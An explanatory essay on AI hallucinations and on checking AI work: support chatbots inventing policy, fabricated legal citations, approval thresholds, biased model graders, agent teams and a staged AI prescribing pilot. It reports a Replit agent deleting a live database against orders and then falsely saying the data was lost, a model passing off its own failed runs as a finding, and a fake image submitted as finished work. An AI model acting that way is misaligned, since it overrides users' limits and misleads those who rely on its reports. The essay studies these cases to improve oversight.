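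The chatbot's answer was a hallucination by the usual definition, but it may not be evidence about LLMs. Xu and colleagues cite the case as a loss caused by an LLM. However, the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The chatbot could have been an older program repeating a badly written script.

In a clearer case from April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding tool, had begun logging some programmers out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got a reply signed "Sam", which said each subscription covered only one device. Sam was an AI system, and it had made the policy up. Users shared the reply online, and some cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised and promised to label AI-written support emails.

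Three months later, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. The deletion was an unauthorised action rather than a false statement, so it wasn't a hallucination. But the agent then hallucinated that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin restored it by returning to an earlier version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from those used in development.

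Courts have dealt with many cases of invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers suing an airline cited judgments that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions involving material that AI had invented. The rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings use AI or how many inventions courts miss. A person had signed each filing, so requiring a human in the process is not enough unless that person looks up the cases.

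A 2026 error did no damage because it happened in a test. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion was false, so it counts as a hallucination, but it resulted from a faulty inference from real data. Searching the web would not have revealed the error, so someone had to examine the set-up to find out why so many runs were empty.

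### Matching the check to the failure

The examples call for different checks, and each check has its own weakness:

| Failure | Suitable check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about a rare fact or a company's policy | Find the source and show the relevant passage | The source is out of date, or the answer goes beyond it |
| Miscounted letters or items | Run a short program | The program counts the wrong thing |
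| Faulty code or proof | Run tests or a proof checker | The tests don't cover what the user wanted |
| Missed unstated constraint | Write out the goal and its requirements before acting | The list omits the same requirement |
| Costly or irreversible action | Have a person approve it | The person approves without looking |

Looking up the policy would probably have prevented the errors at Air Canada and Cursor. Air Canada's chatbot could have quoted the page that stated the rule. Cursor had no such page, so a search should have found nothing, and the support system should then have passed the question to an employee. A program can check whether a cited legal case exists, but a lawyer still has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument.

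Counting is the easiest problem to solve. Reasoning models now rarely need help with it, but code is still a sensible choice when the exact number matters, because someone else can rerun it.

Unstated constraints are harder, since instructions to list the requirements first have had mixed results. But an agent can show its list to the user. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest flight to a wedding. If the agent lists only the destination, the date and the price limit, the user can see that the list omits arriving before the ceremony. Checking the list takes a few seconds and lets the user correct the error before the agent buys a ticket.

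Lemkin's order to stop making changes was not a reliable safeguard, because a prompt affects what a model is likely to write but doesn't block a command. A database account without permission to delete anything would have blocked the command whatever the model wrote. Similarly, when an action needs approval, the software should block it until a person agrees, instead of relying on the model to request approval.

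OpenAI normally gives users of its Codex and ChatGPT Work agents two protections: an automatic review and a policy on when the agent should ask for confirmation. It reports that, on computer tasks selected to provoke bad behaviour, GPT-6 Astra avoided unintended consequences better with extra protections than without them.

Approval works only if people pay attention. A user who is asked for permission 200 times a day will soon click "yes" without reading. Developers can have the agent ask less often by making more actions reversible, for example by saving a copy of a database before each change. They can then reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or publishing a document.

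### Choosing when to hand over a question

An agent can abstain from answering a question and pass it to a person, much as it can ask for approval before acting. The more harm a wrong answer would do, the more confident the agent should be before it answers, just as a test-taker needs more confidence when wrong answers carry a larger penalty.

Suppose an airline pays C$8 for an employee to answer a question, and a wrong answer about bereavement fares costs it C$812, as in Moffatt's case. If a chatbot has probability p of being right, then on average an automatic answer costs

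(1 − p) × 812.

If the chatbot's answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C$812. This is less than C$8 only if 1 − p is below 8/812, or about 1%, so the chatbot should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about the size of hand luggage costs C$20, the threshold falls to 60%.

These figures assume that employees never make mistakes. If they are wrong about bereavement fares 1% of the time, handing over the question costs 8 + 0.01 × 812, or C$16.12, and the threshold for the chatbot falls by only one percentage point, to 98%.

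The threshold is more sensitive to whose losses count. If only one misled customer in ten demands compensation, the airline's average cost per error falls to about C$81 and its threshold to about 90%. The other nine still lose money, but their losses don't appear in the airline's accounts. Rulings like the one against Air Canada give companies a reason to count those losses.

The airline also can't rely on the model's own estimate of p, because models have tended to overestimate their chances of being right even when a prompt stated the penalty for errors. It could instead collect past questions, have employees mark the chatbot's answers, and measure its accuracy separately for each type of question and level of stated confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 marked answers with no mistakes, since a chatbot with a 1% error rate would answer 300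 questions without an error only about 5% of the time. The airline would have to repeat the test whenever the model or the fare rules changed.

### When models judge the work

Marking hundreds of answers by hand is expensive, so companies may want a second model to do it. The Remote Labor Index, a test based on 240 real freelance projects, provides evidence on how well this works. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's and decide whether it is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

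The Center also tried automatic graders. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article about the results, reports that the graders ranked the models roughly correctly but greatly exaggerated their success. Human evaluators accepted GPT-5.5's work on 6.3% of projects and Claude Opus 4.8's on 8.3%. The automatic scores were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8. The graders had been adjusted to match human judgements of older models, and that adjustment did not carry over to newer ones.

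Judging this work is itself difficult for an agent, because it has to open the files in the right software and inspect them as a client would. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of the finished object. An evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape.

Yet a second agent can help while the work is in progress. In the same round of tests, a critic agent opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center credits this process with turning extra spending into better work. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% with it, although its budget was up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Criticism is useful even if it finds only some of the faults, but final approval is much harder because the reviewer has to notice every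 serious one.

Models may also be biased judges. In the November round of Epoch's study, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Earlier experiments found similar biases. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that when products and academic papers were each described once by a person and once by an LLM, models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to choose the LLM's version. In a hiring experiment whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written themselves, even when the researchers controlled for quality.

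The reason for this preference is uncertain. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may favour a style because it is familiar, or because the model treats it as good and so writes that way itself. In either case, removing the author's name would help little, since the style would remain. The bias can also extend to other models in the same family, so a checker from a different developer may be somewhat better. A test that the work either passes or fails doesn't depend on a checker's taste.

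### Teams that leave the checking to others

Adding more agents can even reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

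No program could both catch enough of the sepsis cases and keep costs low enough. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the sepsis patients and no one else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing more cases and spending more money.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and each programmer wrote one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The drop was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't infer how a team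 will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

The researchers attribute the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, discover that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across the five models from 24 points to about four, so they explain 84% of it.

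This figure needs some caution because another Claude model identified the behaviours from the agents' records, and the researchers gave it the outcome of each run beforehand. They told it to mark a behaviour only if it could quote evidence, but being told that a program had missed many patients could still have influenced which behaviours it marked. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

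The results for possible remedies are more direct, because the researchers changed how the teams worked and measured the programs they produced:

- **Peer review** did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were other programmers, dedicated agents or the manager. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not change this.
- **A group chat** helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.
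- **A safety lead**, one agent with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, often helped.
- **A safety lead and a written safety specification** together worked best. They brought teams close to the single agent's results in most cases, though not for Claude Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they used the single agent's choice as the standard. A team that missed more patients also spent less, so the results reflect a shift in priorities as well as neglect. But someone who tested one agent and then deployed nine would have ended up with a much more dangerous program than the test suggested. Companies need to test the whole team and make one agent or person responsible for the combined result.

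### Reducing review in stages

A company can also begin with full human review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah authorised Nolla Health to let its AI system, Nolla Derm, issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. Patients must be adults, and they fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles before the system proposes a treatment.

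ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

| Stage | Who reviews the prescriptions | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians, who must approve every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician, who reviews every case | Afterwards, at least once a week |
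| After that | A physician, who reviews a 10% sample and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Monthly for the sample |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

This plan follows much of the critics' advice while still allowing automation. Because the system is limited to one mild condition and a narrow group of drugs, most errors would do little harm. That is especially important in the second stage, when a patient might use the wrong cream for a week before a physician notices, a delay that would be unacceptable for a drug that could kill someone in a day.

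The safety targets are less demanding than they sound. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and 500 patients without one would rule out only rates above about 0.6%. A 95% agreement rate allows five disputed prescriptions in the first 100 and doesn't distinguish a minor difference in strength from a dangerous mistake. Physicians may also agree with the system more often if they see its proposal before choosing a treatment themselves.

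Sampling catches frequent errors better than rare ones. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect makes a physician more likely to see the harmful errors, but a treatment that doesn't work may never produce a report.

Such a scheme also needs a rule for restoring closer review. A new version of a model can hallucinate more than the last, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, so evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. When a prescribing system changes its underlying model, closer review should resume until evidence about the new model justifies lighter review.
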